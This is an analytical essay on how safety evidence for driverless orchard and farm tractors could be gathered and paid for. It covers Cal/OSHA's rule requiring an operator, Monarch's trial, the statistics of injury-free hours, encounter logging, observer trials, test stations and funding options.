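According to Agri-Pulse, Cal/OSHA staff also publicly criticized Monarch for demonstrating the tractor with a test dummy. A demonstration proves little, but a dummy was the right tool for this stage. Cal/OSHA would have learned more from a few thousand staged encounters with dummies in different postures and clothing than from five years of the same tractor mowing an empty vineyard.

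### What the clean hours were worth

In December 2021, four months after it won approval and before the trial had finished, Monarch petitioned the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board to change the rule for everyone. It reported 590 hours of autonomous operation, 40,498 detections of people and no injuries. Berg judged this too little to conclude that the tractor was as safe as one with an operator at the controls. The board agreed, called new rules premature and told its staff to follow the trial.

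By the 3/*T* rule, 590 injury-free hours rule out only injury rates above about one per 200 hours, so Berg was right about the hours. The software recorded 40,498 detections in that time, more than one a minute, so it probably counted the same few people many times. If the detections were independent encounters in which the tractor had to stop, they would rule out a failure rate above one in 13,500. The count also leaves out anyone the tractor failed to detect.

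An operator should have been aboard for all or nearly all of those hours, because Cal/OSHA did not approve the second stage until January 2022. The record is therefore evidence about the tractor and its operator together. Agri-Pulse also reports that Monarch's 2021 data covered nearly 3,000 miles in more than 500 hours, which would be an average of 5 or 6 miles per hour, well above the 3.1 that the variance allowed.

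Monarch later reported a larger total of more than 1,300 hours over two years without accidents, injuries or close calls, according to Precision Farming Dealer (2022). At a later board hearing, Jeff Jurgens of AEM said that more than 500 autonomous machines had worked 350,000 safe hours in over 40 countries, and that "we can no longer say that we don't have the data."

| Record without an injury | Hours | Injury rates it rules out, with 95% confidence |
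|---|---|---|
| Monarch's petition | 590 | Above one per 200 hours |
| First two stages of the trial, if completed | 1,000 | Above one per 330 hours |
| Monarch's total in 2022 | 1,300 | Above one per 430 hours |
| AEM's worldwide total | 350,000 | Above one per 117,000 hours |

Cal/OSHA's own trial could have shown how often workers came near the tractor and what the tractor did each time, but only with workers in the field. Counting injuries during the trial could not have shown equal safety.

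AEM's total is large enough to be informative if "safe" means that nobody was injured and if manufacturers hear about every injury. It is still hard to apply to any one model. Jurgens counted 31 driverless models. If they shared the hours equally, each would have about 11,300, which rules out only injury rates above one per 3,800 hours. AEM also did not report how many people the machines encountered.

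Comparing deaths would take even more operating hours. Farm work kills about 26 of every 100,000 American workers a year, according to government figures that Agri-Pulse cites. If each works 2,000 hours a year, that is one death per 7.7 million hours, so a machine would have to run for 23 million hours without a death to show that it does no worse. This benchmark is crude because it covers every kind of farm work. A Cal/OSHA engineer told the board that tractors caused 14 deaths in California between 2017 and 2022, but nobody gave the number of hours those tractors had worked.

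Neither Cal/OSHA nor the board said how much data would be enough, which a company would want to know before deciding whether to pay for a trial.

### A committee, a layoff and a pause

In August 2024 Cal/OSHA relaxed its position slightly. According to Western Livestock Journal's *Farm groups seek new autonomous tractor regulation*, the agency issued a memorandum explaining that farmers may use driverless machines when no people are present, because a field without employees is not a workplace under its jurisdiction. This helps growers who can keep people out of their fields, but most of the driverless hours California farms can now legally accumulate will include no encounters with people.

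The board told its new committee to "make a plan for data collection", according to the invitation to the committee's first meeting (Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Virtual Autonomous Agricultural Tractors Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025)). Members from manufacturers, growers, unions, state agencies and universities met three times between March and August 2025. Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA's plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback* reports that they found almost no hard data on injuries involving autonomous tractors, in California or abroad.

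Staff then drew up four options, ranging from case-by-case approval to no new rules. The board discussed them on November 20, 2025, and declined to vote. AEM's *California Advocacy* (2025) presents this as a victory and reports that the committee was ordered to find a faster approach. The board's chair, Joe Alioto, described the report as purely informational and promised to take as much time as the subject needed.

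The day before, Monarch had filed notice that it was laying off 97 workers. The board had been waiting since 2022 for a trial by this one company, which was now collapsing. The Mendocino Voice (2026) checked every board agenda from January through August 2026 and found no item on autonomous equipment. *Cal/OSHA Advisory Committees*, a list by the trade publication Cal-OSHA Reporter, gives August 2025 as the committee's last meeting and no date for the next. Under its terms, the variance ended on August 6, 2026, unless Cal/OSHA extended it.

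### Who would bear the risk

Growers and manufacturers argue that the rule causes injuries. Rollovers are the leading cause of fatal farm accidents, and they can't crush a driver who isn't aboard. Driverless tractors also mean that nobody has to sit beside a tank of pesticide. Michael Miiller of the California Association of Winegrape Growers told the board it was "creating a needless risk". Tim Bucher, whose company Agtonomy makes software for driverless farm equipment, has rolled tractors himself and has friends who died in tractor accidents.

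Unions are mostly concerned with a different group, the workers near the tractor. Jassy Grewal of the United Food and Commercial Workers worried about those in front of it or behind it when something goes wrong. Unions also fear job losses, over which Cal/OSHA has no authority, and they objected to how the trial was run. Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board blocks driverless tractors in California* reports that David Thomas, the board's chair at the time, insisted that Monarch had to involve worker representatives "at some point". Another board member, Laura Stock, expected heavy underreporting and said she would trust the data only if unions took part.

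Both sides can be right. If driverless tractors prevented ten deaths among drivers and caused three among pickers, total deaths would fall by seven, but the pickers would be worse off and would gain nothing from the drivers' safety. Total injuries would not show this, so California needs separate counts for people on the tractor and people around it. No one rides a machine without a seat, so only the second count is missing for it.

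Farmworkers have said little in the hearings. Hernan Hernandez, a former farmworker who runs the California Farmworker Foundation, phoned in to the board's hearing after hours of discussion and was the first farmworker to speak. He said workers put safety first but many also want the better-paid jobs the machines might bring.

### The circle, and the ways around it

According to Miiller, the committee was at an impasse because the unions wanted data from California farms, and "that data cannot be collected under existing law". Growers are not allowed to run driverless tractors near workers because nobody has shown that it is safe, but the most direct evidence would come only from running them near workers.

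Companies can gather some evidence despite this circular problem. A variance permits the work that the rule forbids, but only Monarch had completed the variance process by late 2025. Agtonomy had applied in January 2025. Investors in start-ups think in periods of about 18 months, according to Connie Bowen of the investment firm Farmhand Ventures, so 19 months of negotiation is enough to put most of them off. Companies can also stage encounters with dummies, or record real ones from a tractor with a driver, without permission to run driverless.

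The bigger problem with Miiller's explanation is that the rule applies only in California. "In every other state, we operate freely," Bucher told Western Livestock Journal. If the rule were the main cause, the missing evidence would be available from Iowa and Florida, but the committee found almost none anywhere.

Some data exist from other states. Evan Pope of Sabanto, which makes autonomous tractors, said his company had repeatedly tried to give Cal/OSHA records from Illinois, Iowa, Florida and Texas. Labor representatives and the board's executive officer replied that Californian farming differs too much from row crops in the Midwest. They were right to be cautious, since an orchard has more people in it and more foliage that can hide them. But records from cornfields can still show how often a brake or a computer fails, and refusing them altogether discarded that evidence. In Agri-Pulse's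 *California weighs benefit of standards proxy data in autonomous agriculture*, Shutske suggested that people's trust in the data matters more than where the data come from.

### Injuries without a label, acres without people

When a tractor runs over a worker, a clerk later assigns codes to the injury report. If the code is only "tractor", a researcher cannot tell whether anyone was driving. This is the main reason the committee found so little evidence. *Emerging Technology in Agriculture* (2023) describes efforts at NIOSH, the American research institute for workplace safety, to identify injuries involving automation and robots more reliably. American injury codes have only recently changed to identify autonomous machines, and the change does not apply to older records.

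Finding no recorded injuries is therefore weak evidence that there were none. Even with perfect labels it would be weak, because no one knows the exposure. The Center for Digital Agriculture at the University of Illinois reports in *Safety for Emerging Robotics and Autonomous Agriculture (SAFER AG) Workshop* (2026) that autonomous tractors farmed over a million acres in North America in spring 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Acres are a poor unit of exposure because the time needed to cover them varies widely. AEM's machines took 350,000 hours to cover a little over a million acres, while a fleet pulling wide tillage tools might take 50,000 hours. Neither acres nor hours measure how many people the tractors encountered.

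Local officials can't supply the missing numbers either. In Mendocino County, six robots have been treating 200 acres of vines with ultraviolet light at night. The county's agricultural commissioner, Angela Godwin, told The Mendocino Voice that her office neither registers nor inspects such machines. It hears about new ones from growers, announcements and field days.

Evidence is harder to build up because fleets are small and varied. Kernazitskas wrote that these machines come in "almost limitless forms", from a robot that milks cows to a cart that collects grain from a moving combine. One of Kernazitskas's examples is GUSS, an orchard sprayer with no driver's seat. A single remote operator supervises up to ten of them. A season without accidents for GUSS, which has a laser scanner and a touch-sensitive bumper, is very little evidence that a camera-guided tractor pulling a mower is safe.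 Yancy Yap, a Cal/OSHA engineer, raised the same problem for tractors of a single type, which may carry different cameras and lidar.

Waymo avoids most of this because it owns its cars, runs much the same system in all of them and must report its crashes. A tractor maker, by contrast, sells its machines to hundreds of farms. Much of the equipment carries a recorder like an aircraft's black box, according to Kernazitskas, so manufacturers may already have some of the missing evidence. But they have no general duty to publish it, and a company that disclosed its near misses when its competitors didn't would look more dangerous than they do.

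### Risk assessment with an empty column

Engineers normally assess a new machine before it has any accident record, but their usual methods rely on records from older machines. In failure modes and effects analysis, a team rates how severe and how likely each failure is. Hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), which carmakers use, does much the same for whole hazards. For a tractor's brakes, the team can look up decades of failures. For a neural network that mistakes a crouching picker for a bush, the team can rate the severity (death) but has no past records from which to estimate the probability.

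Suppose one expert thinks that someone comes near the orchard tractor every ten hours and that the tractor fails to detect one person in 20. It would then hit someone about once in 200 hours. Another expert thinks that someone comes near it once in 1,000 hours and that it fails to detect one person in 1,000, so it would hit someone about once in a million hours. The two estimates differ by a factor of 5,000, but without measurements neither expert can show that the other is wrong, and a manufacturer under pressure to launch will prefer the second estimate.

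*Safety Risk Assessment of an Autonomous Agricultural Machine*, which tried the standard methods on a machine called TerraPreta, concluded that techniques requiring historical failure data can't effectively reduce the risk of machines that have none. This slightly overstates the problem, because a team can list hazards without that data, and if it thinks of the crouching picker, it can lower the tractor's speed without knowing the probability of an accident. *Risk Assessment Methods for Autonomous Agricultural Machines* more accurately calls the same methods a useful starting point. Without failure data, however, the team can't use them to decide whether the lower speed is low enough.

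The shortage also affects what researchers study. The 2023 University of Illinois review covered mostly papers on sensing obstacles, and it also found little on human factors such as ergonomics. Salah Issa, the specialist responsible for the review, was not surprised that so few papers dealt with risk assessment, because most engineering methods for it rely on historical data, according to the university's agricultural college. A doctoral student can film people in an orchard and publish a better detector within a year, whereas estimating how often a tractor hurts someone requires a fleet, several seasons and a manufacturer willing to share its logs.

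The neglect of human factors may matter just as much. Someone has to supervise those ten sprayers, and pickers who have seen a tractor stop for them many times may start stepping in front of it. Manufacturers can't learn how well the supervisor will perform or how the pickers will behave by improving the detector.

### Mines, building sites and warehouses

NIOSH officials told the California agencies in 2019 that driverless farm machines use the same technology as those in transportation, mining and construction. Records from those industries would be useful here if they could substitute for the missing farm records.

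Mining has the longest experience with driverless work machines. Driverless trucks have hauled iron ore in Western Australia since 2008. Mines keep people on foot away from them, and the vehicles that share their roads broadcast their positions. In 2014 a driverless truck still collided with a water cart that had a driver in it, and the state's mining regulator published a report so that other mines could learn from the collision. The report is useful for finding hazards, but calculating a collision rate would also require knowing how often the trucks and the driven vehicles met.

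Accident-free hours at a mine are mainly evidence that keeping people away from driverless trucks works. They provide some evidence for the safety of a driverless tractor mowing in an orchard with locked gates, but almost none for one working in an orchard full of pickers, because the mine trucks seldom have to recognize a person on foot.

Warehouse robots meet people far more often, so their operators could measure in weeks how often the robots fail to stop. But warehouses are much easier to work in, with level floors, steady light, trained adults and no plants to block the sensors. Public injury records are limited here too. Larry Layne of NIOSH did a keyword search of American workplace death records from 1992 to 2017 and found 41 deaths that involved robots. Most of those robots were fixed in place, like the arms on an assembly line, and about seven of the deaths involved mobile robots.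 The records don't include the hours that robots worked, so they can't be used to calculate a death rate.

Building sites are probably the closest match to farms, with dust, mud, people on foot and a layout that changes every week. These conditions also make them unlikely to have the large, uniform fleets that would produce good evidence on safety.

Safety devices may carry over from machines with drivers to driverless ones better than statistics do. In 2019 Berg described a visit to a mushroom farm in Watsonville that was testing a warning system after a large vehicle killed a worker on foot the year before. Each vehicle had a driver and carried a magnetic field generator, and workers wore receivers that alerted both the worker and the driver when they came too close. Leaves and posture don't affect such a system, and Cal/OSHA thought it could make driverless machines safer, although it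 knew of none that used it. A mine or a warehouse can give a receiver to everyone who enters. On an orchard, the pickers could wear receivers, but a child from the farmhouse would not have one.

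## How could the missing evidence be produced, and who would pay for it?

Driverless tractors already record much of the missing evidence, because their cameras and lidars scan the surroundings all day, but few people outside the manufacturers see the recordings. The most developed proposals for using them come from SAFER AG (Safety for Emerging Robotics and Autonomous Agriculture), a series of American workshops for researchers, manufacturers and officials that Shutske has helped to lead since 2022.

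### Logging encounters

Shutske wants manufacturers to spend several seasons recording encounters, the responses of the safety functions, and the conditions in which close calls and successful stops occurred. For the orchard tractor, each log entry would give the time and place, the tractor's speed, the distance at which it first detected the person, the closest distance between them, and the software version. The manufacturer could then calculate encounters per hour and the share in which the tractor detected the person late.

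The log also shows when farmers use the machine in ways its designers didn't expect, as they often do. farmdoc (2024), an extension service at the University of Illinois, describes a company that bought an autonomous pressure washer for its barns, hoping to save one full-time job. The company saved only 10–20% of one and began sending people into the barn with a pressure washer. Another example is a lidar sensor with duct tape on it. A safety case that assumed an empty barn and a clean sensor would be wrong about both, and a count of injury-free hours would not reveal the errors.

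A log can be misleading because it omits people the sensors missed. The GUSS orchard sprayer has the equipment to check its lidar independently. Rice Farming reports that the sprayer uses lidar to detect people and obstacles, and that supervisors wear a vest that makes the machine pause when it is within 30 feet of them. Suppose the vests register 400 approaches, and the lidar detects the supervisor before the pause in 392 of them. The lidar then missed the supervisor in 2% of approaches, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9% to 3.9%. This figure applies only to adults in vests who know the machine. To include visitors and children, someone has to check samples of the video.

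### Pooling the records

One manufacturer may need years to collect enough encounters. Shutske and colleagues therefore suggest that manufacturers pool anonymized records by task and sensor type, for example the records from all lidars on tractors doing tillage.

Pooling assumes that the machines in a group are alike, which is doubtful for detection. Suppose ten models contribute the same number of encounters. Nine fail to stop in 0.1% of them and one fails in 5%. The pooled failure rate is 0.59%, which is nearly six times the good models' rate and less than an eighth of the bad one's. Because the records are anonymous, a farmer can't tell which model to avoid. The maker of the bad model may also decide not to contribute, which would lower the pooled rate to 0.1%.

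Encounter rates are much better suited to pooling. How often a picker walks in front of a tractor depends mostly on the crop, the task and how the farm organizes its work, and much less on who made the tractor. Ten manufacturers could pool their records from apple harvests to get a good estimate of that rate and of how much it varies between farms. Each would still have to measure its own detector's miss rate.

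Somebody also has to run the pool. Agri-Pulse reported that at the California committee's first meeting, Emily Bryson of the state's pesticide regulator warned that agencies lacked the capacity to filter that much data, and that it might be obsolete by the time they received it. That is a good reason to have a university or an independent institute run the pool, and another reason to begin with encounter rates, since a new software version doesn't change how pickers work.

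### A database of near misses

A central database would collect reports of near misses from many farms. American aviation has had a similar system since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers report incidents to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. With a farm version, one farmer's report of tape on a sensor could reach every manufacturer.

The database would help people discover hazards but would be a poor way to measure them. Suppose one manufacturer's tractors generate 60 reports per 100,000 hours and a competitor's generate 15. The first manufacturer's tractors may be four times as dangerous, or their owners may be four times as willing to report. Similarly, a rise in reports after a safety campaign could be good news, because it could mean that owners are reporting hazards they would previously have ignored.

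Automatic recording reduces this problem. Manufacturers could define a near miss as any encounter in which a person comes within 2 meters of a moving machine, and have the software report each one. The California committee put mandatory data records, or a black box, on its agenda for May 2025 (Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Autonomous Agricultural Tractors Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025)). Rob Carrion, who represented a union of machine operators on the committee, argued that information on near misses would lead to better decisions. The database would also need reports from workers to cover people the software did not detect.

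### Trials with an observer

In a supervised trial, a trained observer walks near the tractor, or watches it remotely, and can stop it. The observer counts the people the tractor misses as well as those it detects. Shutske points to mining and construction, where companies introduced autonomous machines in slow, controlled trials, tethering them and tightly defining where they could operate.

The results assume that the observer doesn't change what happens, but a careful observer stops the tractor before a near miss can develop. If the observer stops it for ten people, nobody knows how many of them it would have stopped for on its own. The team can estimate this by replaying the sensor recordings through the software, provided the team counts doubtful cases as failures. Workers may also be more careful while someone is watching.

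Workers may also not be frank. Agri-Pulse reported that when the Standards Board rejected Monarch's petition in 2022, its members discussed why employees might not speak up during a trial. A picker who depends on the farmer for next week's work has little reason to complain about the farmer's new tractor. Worker representatives could collect complaints separately, see the raw records, and have the power to stop the trial.

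Monarch says it tried to involve the unions. According to Agri-Pulse, its chief of staff told the board in 2023 that the unions had replied, "We don't ever see a world where there's not a driver on board." If the company's account is right, participation won't be easy to arrange. Farmworkers have their own reasons to take part. Shutske quotes Hernan Hernandez of the California Farmworker Foundation, who says workers who have spent decades in the fields know exactly what the terrain looks like and how to do the work. They would probably think of more ways a picker could end up under a branch than an engineer would.

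### Independent test stations

American farmers once had a similar problem with exaggerated claims about tractors' power. In 1919, Nebraska passed a law that barred companies from selling a new model there until the state university had tested it. Manufacturers paid for the tests, and the university published the results, which farmers elsewhere also used.

A test station for autonomous machines would stage the same encounters for every model, so buyers could compare the models. German researchers have worked on the equipment. *Concept and Realization of a Novel Test Method* describes a moving test stand for checking how well the sensors on farm robots detect people, and *REDA* describes a way to validate such sensors as outdoor conditions vary. The test results would also meet California's existing standard for reliable data. In material for its committee, the state's Occupational Safety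 and Health Standards Board (2025) treats data as reliable if they are national, peer-reviewed or validated by a third party.

A station's results apply to farms only if its test encounters resemble the ones that happen there, and manufacturers may tune their machines to pass. Nebraska's precedent is also limited, because one software update can make a detector worse, whereas an engine's power doesn't change suddenly. The station would have to retest updated versions, perhaps with a shorter program drawn at random from a large set of encounters so that manufacturers can't prepare for the specific test.

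KAN (2025) notes that the danger zones around driverless farm machines are generally accessible to the public, and wants detection to cover children and people with impaired abilities as well as workers. Putting a child in front of a mower for a trial would be unethical, so the evidence about children has to come mostly from tests with child dummies.

### Counting injuries and machines

Injury surveillance measures harm directly. To calculate a rate, researchers need to know how many people were injured and how much the machines were used, and few countries collect both. South Korea comes close because its government gave researchers a large set of farm machine insurance records. *Incidence Rates of Agricultural Machine-Related Injuries in South Korea* found 6.1 injuries a year per 1,000 machines. The risk for power tillers and powered carts was 2.3 times that for tractors.

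A similar system could identify a very dangerous driverless machine fairly soon. If driverless tractors injured people at the Korean rate, a fleet of 500 would cause about three injuries a year, and the chance of a year without any would be only 5%. But the Korean figure includes drivers, whom a driverless tractor can't injure in the usual way. If people near the machine suffer only a tenth of the injuries, almost 5,000 driverless tractors would have to work for a year without an injury to show that they are no worse for those people than tractors with drivers. Surveillance can therefore help check large fleets, but it can't help decide whether to launch a new model.

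Counting injuries per machine could mislead too, because it ignores how long each machine works. If a tractor that works 1,500 hours a year and one that works 150 each injure one person in a year, the second has ten times as many injuries per hour. Insurance records also omit injuries for which nobody claims.

The United States would have to improve its records first. The national census of fatal work injuries leaves out many deaths on farms, and the farm injury surveys that NIOSH lists run only from 2004 to 2014. *Emerging Technology in Agriculture*, by NIOSH staff, lists collecting data on robot injuries first among four research needs. *Occupational Safety Research Needs in the Field of Robotics and Autonomous Machines* (2025), from the 2022 SAFER AG workshop, calls for a system that tracks exposure as well as harmful events.

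Records of past farm deaths can't give a rate, but they can still help to design trials. A 2021 study by Sandner, Shutske and Powers, included in the documents shared with California's committee, sorted such deaths to inform the design of autonomous machines (Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Documents, Comment Letters and Emails Shared with Committee Members* (2025)). The records show where people were when tractors killed them, so a test station can put its dummies in the same places.

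### Should California start with light machines?

In August 2024 Cal/OSHA's chief, Debra Lee, recommended that the committee focus on machines that are unlikely to injure anyone. According to Agri-Pulse, she would limit them to machines weighing less than 500 pounds, with less than 20 horsepower, travelling at no more than 2 miles per hour. Cal/OSHA called this the "best way to collect data" on how anti-collision technology works around people. Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Flash Report* compared the limits with ordinary ride-on mowers and said the conditions would probably be impossible to meet.

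The physics supports Lee. A 500-pound machine at 2 miles per hour has about 90 joules of kinetic energy. A three-ton orchard tractor at 6 km/h has about 4,200 joules, or 46 times as much. The limits don't make every machine harmless, since a mower blade cuts just as well when the mower moves slowly. Shutske would let a company argue that contact with a 100-pound robot is of little concern, if the company shows this in its risk assessment.

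Some findings from light machines would carry over to heavy tractors. Every manufacturer could use records of how often pickers approach, where they come from and how they stand or crouch. Manufacturers could also use evidence on whether the log records every encounter and how often a sensor gets dirty. Detection results would carry over if the light machine had the tractor's sensors and software, with the sensors mounted on a mast at the tractor's height. The height matters because a camera at knee height sees under branches that would block the view from a tractor. A tractor also shakes its sensors more.

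Evidence from small robots would not carry over to tractors on stopping distances, injury severity, rollovers or the danger from a heavy implement. People may also behave differently. A picker who steps casually around a small robot might keep well away from a tractor, or might expect the tractor to stop because the robot always did.

The same record can support opposite conclusions about the two machines. With similar brakes and reaction time, the light machine needs less than a meter to stop, while the orchard tractor needs 2 meters. If the light machine detects a crouching picker at 1.5 meters, it stops in time, but a tractor with the same detector would hit the picker. A thousand successful stops by light machines are therefore weak evidence about tractors unless the distance of first detection was measured each time, which would make the evidence strong. Lee's proposal is worth adopting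 only if the permits require those measurements.

California may have another source of data that needs no new rule. Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau complained that the ban applies only in agriculture, although similar equipment already works without a rider in parks and along roadsides (Agri-Pulse). A driverless mower in a park encounters children, dogs and people lying on the grass. Its log would contain little data about foliage, but it could record the encounters that are hardest to arrange on a farm.

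### The options and the objections

The four options that the board's staff presented in late 2025 would produce very different amounts of evidence. One would allow only light, slow machines in fields with people. Another would require a safety driver or a nearby observer during testing, loosely following the stages that California's DMV uses for driverless cars. A third would require Cal/OSHA to approve every self-propelled autonomous machine before its sale and companies to report accidents and near misses promptly. The fourth would make no new rules and rely on variances.

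Farm groups objected mainly to the third option. Little doubted that Cal/OSHA, which already had a backlog, could approve each machine without long delays. Michael Miiller of the winegrape growers expected hundreds of applications from dozens of companies. If each application took one engineer three months, 200 would take that engineer 50 years. In 2024, Agri-Pulse reported an objection that even the narrower proposal for light machines could take another decade because of the staff's workload.

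Delay would hurt start-ups most, since many would run out of money before they could sell anything. Several of their advocates therefore preferred no new rules, but start-ups would then have to rely on variances. Connie Bowen of Farmhand Ventures warned that this would tie up the same few officials, and Karen Carte of Agtonomy thought the alternatives were neither sustainable nor efficient.

Waiting can also be harmful. Coryell (2026) points out in *Safety standards could be preventing greater safety in Mendocino County’s vineyards?* that ultraviolet robots let organic vineyards fight disease without spraying. At the end of August 2026, California's code still required a human to direct them.

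Little would rather let machines that meet international standards work around people. This would be quick, but a regulator can't tell from a standard's list of test methods how often a particular tractor fails to detect a crouching picker. Miiller proposed a temporary period in which autonomous machines could run in fields while California collected its own data. That would produce evidence fastest, but it would also expose the most people to the machines before anyone had seen the evidence.

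The observer option seems the best of the four, especially if combined with the third option's duty to report near misses. It would let companies collect evidence around workers without asking Cal/OSHA to judge every design in advance. The agency would still need a numerical threshold for deciding when a company can withdraw the observer.

### A staged study for the orchard tractor

The manufacturer of the orchard tractor could combine these methods in four phases. It still wants to show that the tractor touches someone at most once per 100,000 hours, encounters someone at most once every ten hours, and detects the person late in at most 1% of encounters.

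| Phase | What the team measures | When it stops | Claim the phase supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ten tractors with drivers carry the sensors for a year | Encounters per hour, posture, clothing, people the detector missed | Encounters exceed one per ten hours in any month: revise the case first | How often and in what ways people enter the tractor's path |
| 2. A test station stages 30,000 encounters with dummies | Distance of first detection, stopping distance, contacts | Any contact: fix the cause and start the count again | The tractor fails in fewer than one encounter in 10,000 |
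| 3. Ten driverless tractors work with observers for a year, including harvest | Late detections, missed people, interventions | Any contact or missed person, or a third late detection within 100 encounters | Real encounters go as the station's results predict |
| 4. A hundred tractors work without observers for three years | Contacts, injuries, late detections each month | Any injury, or late detections above 1% in any month | Fewer than one contact per 100,000 hours |

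If each tractor works 1,000 hours, the first phase produces about 1,000 encounters. If 50 of them involve someone lying down, the true share is probably between 4% and 6.5%, and the test station can set its mix of dummies to match. Ten orchards would be better than one, because encounters on the same farm resemble each other.

The second phase needs an exact definition of a successful stop. It could use the 7-foot (2.1-meter) limit from Monarch's trial, which Monarch also proposed in its petition, according to the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Petition File No. 596 Board Staff Evaluation* (2022). The orchard tractor needs 2 meters to stop, so it would have to detect a person about 4.1 meters away, which is close to the existing 4-meter limit for a late detection. The station can report both stops outside 7 feet and contacts with the dummy.

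The thousand encounters in the third phase are meant to test the station's predictions. If detection is late in 3% of encounters in the orchards, compared with 0.5% at the station, the dummies were not realistic enough, and the 30,000 successful stops are much weaker evidence. A thousand encounters are too few to confirm a failure rate of one in 10,000. Even if none ends in contact, they rule out only rates above about one contact per 3,300 hours.

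The limit of three late detections is deliberately strict. If the true share of late detections is 1%, the manufacturer has an 8% chance of reaching the limit by bad luck in its first 100 encounters. If the share is 3.2%, as in September in the earlier example, the chance of reaching it is 62%. A higher limit would cause fewer false alarms but leave an unsafe tractor among the pickers for longer.

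Pickers in the third phase still bear some risk. If nobody were watching, a tractor that only just met the target would have almost a 10% chance of touching someone at least once in 1,000 encounters. The observer should prevent most of these contacts, but the manufacturer still has to tell the pickers about the risk, and the farmer has to offer other work at the same pay to anyone who doesn't accept the risk.

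In the fourth phase, 300,000 hours without a contact would confirm the target directly, but only if the software that protects people stays the same for three years. Comparing safety with that of human-driven tractors, the original goal, would take even longer and requires an injury rate for those tractors, which is not yet available from surveillance.

### What the study would cost

Companies and agencies have published hardly any prices for such work. The closest figure in the car industry is the €365,000 that the Dutch regulator charged Tesla for its review. A rough estimate for the tractor could assume $20,000 to equip each tractor with sensors and $50 for an hour of anyone's time.

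The first phase would then cost $250,000, for ten sets of sensors and 1,000 hours of checking video. The second would cost $225,000 if three people ran 1,500 hours of staged encounters. Observers for 10,000 hours in the third phase would cost $500,000. The total is almost $1 million, excluding the tractors, dummies, insurance and analysis. Having each observer watch two tractors would save $250,000, but the observers might then miss some encounters.

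A large manufacturer can afford this. It might be impossible for a start-up with a few machines and enough money for 18 months.

### Why companies underinvest

Suppose five manufacturers would each gain $100,000 from knowing how often pickers step in front of a tractor. Together they would gain $500,000, twice the $250,000 cost of the first phase. But none will pay $250,000 alone to gain $100,000. Each would prefer to wait for a competitor's results, which economists call a free-rider problem.

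Companies have more reason to pay for trials of their own detectors, because a competitor can't use the results. But they may get nothing in return. They can already sell their machines outside California, and nobody has told them how much evidence would be enough in California. A bad result would also leave them worse off than if they had run no trial, if a plaintiff's lawyer found it.

Safety itself has a similar problem. Shutske expects a single serious accident to affect the public's view of the whole industry. A company that pays for its own safety measures can therefore still lose its market because of a careless competitor.

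Researchers can't easily produce the missing evidence themselves. *Occupational Safety Research Needs in the Field of Robotics and Autonomous Machines* lists the obstacles they reported: logistics, concerns about intellectual property, long timelines and lack of money.

### Money for assurance methods

Britain has put more public and charitable money into methods for arguing that machines are safe than into recording what farm machines do. Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity, and the University of York began the Assuring Autonomy International Programme in 2018 with £12 million. York's SACE method came out of it. In 2024 they followed it with the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, which has £10 million. The British government's research funder also spent £33 million on its Trustworthy Autonomous Systems program, which started in 2020.

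Germany has funded work closer to tractors. InMach's *Project SAFEAI* describes a joint project, apparently funded by the economics ministry, on functional safety in autonomous work machines that use AI. InMach worked on software and control systems and how to verify their safety.

The National Institute of Food and Agriculture (NIFA), which awards research grants for the US Department of Agriculture, sponsored the SAFER AG workshops in 2022 and 2024. The department also funds a project at the University of Wisconsin–Madison to develop and validate a model for reducing the risks of farm automation. The university doesn't say how much funding the project receives. Workshops and models are cheap compared with fleets of machines. The money has mostly paid for deciding which data to collect.

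### Money for trials and data

Little of the funding for data on farm injuries is for autonomous machines. A network of American farm safety researchers reported $9,073,874 in grants for all of farm safety between June 2023 and May 2024, according to NIMSS's *NCERA197*. By comparison, investors put more than $4 billion into agricultural robotics worldwide in 2026, according to the Center for Digital Agriculture, and 0.025% of that would pay for the orchard study.

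NIOSH would be the natural body to run injury surveillance in the US. It supported 12 agricultural safety centers in 2024 and also had a center for robotics research. In April 2025 the US health department laid off most of NIOSH's staff. The department later brought many of them back, but an injury record loses much of its value if collection stops for a year. It is also hard to plan a ten-year surveillance program around an agency that almost closed.

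The EU has spent more on getting farm robots into use. Its agROBOfood network, which started in 2019 with about €16 million, helped companies develop and try out robots. Field trials like these could also produce encounter data at little extra cost, and funders could require an encounter log as a condition of the grant.

Participants at both SAFER AG workshops suggested that federal agencies should pay for research on collecting data from autonomous machines, including data on close calls. Shutske told the California committee that the state could host such a project, which would relieve state agencies of managing the data.

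### Grants, levies, insurers or permits?

Public grants suit the parts that every manufacturer can use: encounter rates, realistic dummies, test methods and injury surveillance. Grant-funded researchers are expected to publish, and they don't sell the machines they study. But a three-year grant can end just as the data become useful, and researchers still depend on manufacturers for access to machines and logs.

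An industry levy would last longer. American cattle producers already pay a compulsory dollar per head to fund beef promotion and research. The first phase of the orchard study would cost $250,000, which is $500 per machine if spread over 500 autonomous machines and $50 if spread over 5,000. A compulsory levy would also end free-riding. Manufacturers might control the money and avoid awkward questions, so worker representatives and independent researchers should have seats on the committee that spends it.

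Insurers know how many machines they insure, and they learn of injuries when people claim. The Korean study shows what researchers can do with those records. Wisconsin's researchers count the insurance industry among the main groups with an interest in their work. An insurer could offer lower premiums to farmers who share their tractors' encounter logs. But insurers are unlikely to pay for a large trial while driverless tractors bring in so little premium income, and they have reasons to keep claims data from competitors.

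Requiring companies to collect evidence as a condition of their permits costs the public least. A regulator could let a company run driverless tractors near people if an observer is present and the company logs every encounter, pays an independent body to check the logs, and publishes the totals. The company would then have a clear reason to collect evidence, because it needs the evidence to get permission to operate without the observer. These conditions burden a start-up more than a large manufacturer, but the regulator could reduce the burden by requiring less evidence for machines that meet few people, such as those that work at night or in a closed orchard.

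Manufacturers should pay for evidence about their own machines as a condition of their permits, and grants or a levy should pay for evidence about how people behave around autonomous machines in general. For the orchard study, the manufacturer would pay about $725,000 for the staged encounters and the observers, and shared funds would cover the remaining $250,000. California could start the shared part next season, with drivers still in their seats.
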